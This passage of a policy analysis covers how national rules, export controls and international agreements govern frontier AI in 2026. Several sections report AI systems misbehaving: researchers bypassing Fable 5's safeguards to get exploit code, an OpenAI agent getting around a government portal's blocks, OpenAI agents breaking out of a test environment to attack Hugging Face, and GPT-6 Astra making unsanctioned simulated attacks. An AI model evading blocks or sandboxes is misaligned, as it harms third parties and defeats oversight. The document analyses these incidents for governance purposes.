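India has relied on existing laws and on voluntary guidance it published in November 2025. Abroad, it has joined both BRICS, with China, and Pax Silica, with the United States, although the two groups have very different aims. It also hosted the 2026 AI summit. These ties let India seek technology and investment from several sources, but neither membership gives it the power to examine a frontier model.

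Canada came close to a national act, but its AI bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. It has since relied mainly on a voluntary code for developers, its own safety institute and international agreements. Of the four, it has moved closest to Europe, as its signatures on three recent texts show:

| Country | Domestic approach to frontier developers | Call for control | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
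|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | Act without fines | No | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Act with small fines | No | No | Yes |
| India | Voluntary guidelines | No | No | Yes |
| Canada | Voluntary code | Yes | Yes | No |

Governments could sign both the European and American texts, as Australia and Singapore did with the call for control and the US-led San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported that Darren Jones, a former British cabinet minister, urged Burnham to sign the call too and offer to broker an agreement with Washington. Jones thought the government had held back partly because AISI's special access to American models gave it a reason to stay aligned with the United States.

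### The costs of each option

Copying the EU's rules would cost companies little, since those that sell in Europe already have to follow them, but it would have political drawbacks for a country outside the EU. Norway already adopts much of the EU's single-market law without a vote in the Council. If Britain copied the AI Act, it would similarly have to follow each amendment or let its own law diverge from the EU's. Britain might also attract American trade threats, which a single country is less able to resist than the EU. In return for copying the rules, Britain could try to get access to the evidence that developers give Brussels. It could offer help with evaluating models, since the Commission's unit for this has only 36 staff.

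Following the United States is cheap for companies and avoids a quarrel with the government that controls most of the supply. But there is no federal law to copy, and loyalty doesn't guarantee access. Although Britain did not sign the call for control, the White House still asked developers to keep their next models from AISI. Good relations may have helped end the dispute within weeks, but Britain would still depend on decisions that American officials make for American reasons.

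Pooling work with peers spreads the expense of testing and gives smaller countries expertise they could not afford alone. AISI has agreements with Germany and Australia, and it met the other national institutes in Seoul in July 2026. Canada's institute joined a British-led fund for research on making AI behave as intended, which began with £15 million, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. However, governments that pool their work must share sensitive findings, and they still need access to models, which Washington could deny to the whole group with one request.

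Middle-sized powers can always test open-weight models, because they can download them without anyone's permission. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested one such model, Kimi K3, which is Chinese. AISI also found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A group without access to American laboratories could still learn what attackers can download now and roughly what the best closed models could do half a year before, but it could not warn anyone about a new closed model before its release.

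Access agreements with developers can provide that warning without legislation. But a developer can end an agreement at any time, and its government can press it to do so. A testing body also has a reason to soften its criticism, because it might lose access to the next model. AISI does not seem to have softened its criticism in September. Days after the White House's request became public, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

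Britain's most promising option is to combine a narrow statute that repeats duties developers already have with agreements covering models they do not sell in Britain. Burnham could introduce the statute without waiting for the G20. It would give AISI or a new regulator a legal right to test the models that British hospitals, banks and ministries use, though it would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1.

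## Can national rules govern risks that cross borders?

National rules can affect people in other countries without a treaty. A government with a large market can set conditions for selling there, and one that controls the supply of chips or models can refuse to export them. Foreign legislators may also copy a law they like. Governments had used all three routes for frontier AI by the end of 2026, but AI agents had also caused accidents abroad that national rules did little to prevent.

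### The Brussels Effect

Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than several. Anu Bradford named this the Brussels Effect, and her 2020 book of that title argues that it depends on five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move out of reach, which she calls an inelastic target. Companies must also find it hard or expensive to treat the regulated market separately, which she calls non-divisibility.

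The EU's market is so large that few developers would give it up to avoid publishing a safety framework, which gives the EU leverage over most commercial models. The EU lacks this leverage when a developer doesn't want to sell a model in Europe, as with Mythos 5.1.

The Commission has strong legal powers but few evaluators. A developer that expects superficial checks has less reason to change its practices worldwide.

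The EU's rules are the broadest, but they aren't the strictest on every point. Illinois will require yearly outside audits. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, whereas the shortest deadline in the EU's Code of Practice is two days. A company that wants a single worldwide procedure would have to combine the strictest parts of several laws, not just the EU's.

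Bradford's fourth condition is that rules target consumers, who mostly stay where they are, rather than capital, which can move. The AI Act meets this condition for sales, since a developer that moved from Paris to Texas would still need to comply to serve Europeans. It meets the condition less well for dangers that arise before a sale, because a developer can train and test a model outside Europe, and an accident there may happen before the EU's rules clearly apply.

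Some duties are harder than others to confine to one market. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, protecting a model's parameters against theft protects everyone, and one set of safety tests can serve every market. Release dates and features are much easier to vary by market because a company can block users by country, as Europe's late product launches show. The Brussels Effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, is therefore most plausible for security and testing, and least plausible for limits on what users may do with a model.

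### Imitation and convergence

CSIS found the same four basic measures in nine frameworks, but it doubts that the similarities between rules on both sides of the Atlantic are due to a Brussels Effect, in which the EU exports its rules. Joe Biden's executive order had already introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, when EU negotiators were still working on their chapter for general-purpose models. State legislators later adopted the American figure.

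The texts then developed at the same time, often with help from the same people, and the same few companies lobbied in each place. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported the California bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed, and soon afterwards began chairing the working group on risk mitigation for the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and a co-author of the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto.

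The nine frameworks have overlapping advisers and lobbyists, so their agreement is weaker evidence that safety frameworks work than nine independent findings would be. CSIS cites an assessment by the nonprofit SaferAI that gave the best company only 34 per cent for the maturity of its risk management.

Legislators also tend to copy the version of a bill that passed. After California passed the milder SB 53, bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like it. CSIS calls this a "lock-in effect". An earlier New York draft would have barred developers from deploying models whose risks were too high, but legislators removed that provision.

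The remaining differences are mostly about scope:

| | California and New York | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with at least $500 million in revenue | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes with little human control, loss of control | Also large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights |
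| Harm that counts | Roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage for a catastrophic risk | A serious incident can be one death or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Developers disclose whether they used it | The Code calls for it, with exceptions |

A company can deal with different deadlines by meeting the shortest one. Differences in scope are harder to deal with, because a law's scope determines whether anyone has to examine a model at all. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's heaviest duties but under neither state law. If its developer tests it to comply with EU rules and sells the same version in Ohio, Americans benefit from a rule that their own legislators chose not to make. Crediting the EU with that benefit requires evidence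 that the developer would not have run the tests anyway.

### Control over chips

A country that supplies a technology can influence countries where it has no customers to protect, as the American chip rule of November 2026 shows. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a US government measure of chip speed) to companies based in China or certain other countries.

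That is roughly the combined speed of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations at the chip speed assumed earlier for verifying training runs. A Chinese developer therefore can't legally rent enough American chips for a frontier training run at one foreign site, or at several linked data centres, which count as one site, unless the US government approves.

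Exporters must also obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough, US officials presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. A data centre in Malaysia therefore has to investigate who owns its customers because of a US rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the duty can apply to chips already installed there if the data centre later starts using them for restricted customers.

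Friendly governments gain little control over such rules. Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day the United States released the chip rule, which requires new licences for many shipments to Singapore and the Emirates and makes it harder for Israeli chip designers to have their products made abroad. Other countries also cannot rely on the policy staying the same. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had replaced a presumption of denial for some chip exports to China with case-by-case review.

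### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has also restricted models themselves. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export-control directive arrived on 12 June and barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

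The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. The company had an interest in playing down the problem. Outsiders cannot easily weigh its account against the government's, because the letter gave no details of the security concern.

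On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, partly relaxed the restrictions. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after adding a new filter. It said the filter blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often.

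*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. The department kept the right to bring the restrictions back. That threat may help explain why developers cooperate with Washington's informal requests, such as the one in September to keep new models from Britain's testing institute.

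A treaty body could not have acted this quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). If Amazon's technique had unlocked a serious attack tool, stopping the model within hours would have protected hospitals abroad as well as in the United States.

But the government acted quickly under legal powers it may not have had. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a law allowing temporary controls on emerging technology and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. That rule covers particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. In three earlier opinions, the bureau had also said that using software remotely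 is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

The government might argue that access transfers technology because a rival can train its own model on thousands of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet US rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the restrictions a week later, which may leave the question for a future case.

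Foreign users had no vote in the decision to withdraw Fable 5 and no warning of it. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost the model (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test the model's safeguards before its launch, but Britain had no say in its withdrawal. The European Commission could only insist that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as Techzine reported.

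A government acting alone ignores the protection its rules give foreigners, and it can also ignore the harm they suffer when it blocks a useful model. For the first two weeks, Americans lost access too, so the US government had its own voters and companies to consider, which indirectly protected foreigners. The decision of 26 June weakened that protection by restoring Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners.

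The episode also gave other governments a reason to look for other suppliers. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage at first but encourage allies to depend less on American AI. Reducing that dependence will take time. The EU gets more than 80 per cent of its technology from outside the bloc, and a law the Commission proposed in June aims to triple its data-centre capacity over five to seven years.

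### An American agent on an Australian website

The controls of June 2026 stopped foreigners from using an American model but could not prevent an American company's AI agent from reaching a foreign computer. On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on medicine spending in Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a government statistics portal refused some of the agent's requests and the agent found a way around the blocks. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

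The Australian government learned of the breach on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that OpenAI spotted the activity in August and then reported it by email to a public mailbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts later revealed delays within the Australian government too.

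Australia's law against computer intrusion applied, but it is poorly suited to the case because such laws usually require a person who meant to gain access without permission, and OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend. Australian police would probably need cooperation from OpenAI, an American company, or from the US government to reach the staff and records that could show whether anyone intended the breach. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 against OpenAI, but that law mostly requires reports about deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, and this breach involved none of them.

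A shared reporting rule would have helped only if its deadline was short. OpenAI discovered the activity sometime in August. A 15-day deadline could have expired as late as 15 September, after OpenAI told Canberra. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 3 September at the latest. Neither deadline would have shortened the weeks between the breach and its discovery. To do that, rules would have to require developers to check what their agents do during tests.

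### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face was more serious, though easier to place under national law. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report.

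Both companies are based in the United States, so American prosecutors could investigate without asking another government for help. They would still face the problem of intent. The European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against model providers.

The main gap was in prevention, because no binding standard in the United States specified how securely developers must isolate agents during cyber tests. A shared standard would matter to other countries because an agent that can reach the internet can attack a server anywhere. The standard could also require developers to search their records for similar incidents after an attack. OpenAI found the breach in Australia by doing this voluntarily after July.

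### Models that anyone can download

An export control works only while the supplier controls every copy of a model, which no one can do with an open-weight model. In the June suspension, Washington could cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 but not to Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that Anthropic said could reproduce Fable 5's results.

Several national rules might apply to such a model, but each leaves part of the risk uncovered. The AI Act covers an open-weight model with systemic risk if its developer offers it in the EU. The Commission could fine the developer and order a recall, but it could not retrieve copies from private computers, and it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European business. China's government could act before publication, but its rules on generative AI do not cover models published for people abroad.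 Any other country can prosecute a person who uses the model to commit a crime, if it can find that person.

A shared rule would have to require testing before a model's weights are published, and it would need China's support. Critics fairly object that this could slow the supply of cheap models, which are especially useful to poorer countries. A rule that covered only models capable of helping with pathogens or large cyberattacks would leave most open-weight models alone. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, so even without China, other countries can still use that time to fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them.

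### Accepting each other's tests

Governments could fill some of these gaps without creating a world regulator. Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's safety tests in place of its own. The EU and the United States already accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. Each assessed the other's inspectors before relying on them and kept the right to send its own.

Developers would save time and send their models to fewer test sites. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one across ten sites would be almost 10 per cent.

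The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient tester, and every other country would then rely on its mistaken results. Governments also disagree about how to interpret a result. In June the Commerce Department thought one bypass justified a worldwide interruption, while Anthropic called it minor.

A common scale would help with the second problem. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate how serious a bypass is. The rating depends on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Governments could share these ratings and still set different limits, but independent testers should assign them because a developer benefits from a low score. Governments could also repeat a random sample of each other's tests to catch lenient testers.

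### Reporting incidents across borders

A common reporting system could use a single form and deadline, and it could require developers to notify each affected country as well as their own government. It would give Australia the direct notice it did not get in June. The planned incident line between Washington and Beijing would not provide that notice, because neither government has promised to pass alerts on.

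Companies and governments worry that reports of AI incidents would reveal weaknesses to attackers or secrets to rivals. Nuclear safety offers a precedent for limiting what countries must disclose. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed, partly because the convention requires basic facts about an accident and leaves reports of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. An AI agreement could similarly require prompt notice of what happened and whom it affected, but keep technical details confidential until the victim has fixed the flaw.

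A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident also gives companies a reason not to check their records, because they never have to report what they haven't found. Governments could require regular checks and impose a larger penalty when a victim finds an incident that the developer should have noticed.

### Chips in return for certified rules

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers a more ambitious plan. Each country would write and enforce its own rules for frontier developers, which would grow stricter over time:

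1. Developers notify the government before a large training run and assess its risks.
2. They protect their models against theft, with help from security agencies if necessary.
3. Auditors check how large data centres use their chips.
4. Regulators decide whether a potentially dangerous model may be released.

An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor these national systems. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. To enforce this, exporters would give each chip an identity number and record who owned it, and inspectors would audit a random sample. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

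The plan's biggest weakness is that it gives the least leverage over the United States, the country that matters most. The United States designs most of the leading chips and has no federal system for an agency to certify. Belfield was writing when Biden's executive order was still in force. Taiwan manufactures most of these chips and could in theory withhold them, but it seems unlikely to do so while it relies on American military support.

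Belfield's plan could still start with countries that import chips and have no frontier developers. Singapore and Brazil depend on licences that American officials can refuse. A certificate with published conditions would give them more predictable access, and exporters would know more about where their chips went. This would repeat the nuclear treaty's unequal bargain, though that bargain has lasted more than half a century. Belfield would also have the agency promote research and share AI's benefits, so members would get something besides inspections.

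Chip controls will probably become less effective as training becomes more efficient, and Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if large training runs were no longer necessary. Until then, the plan could delay the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, provided China does not make enough competitive chips to supply countries that fail certification.
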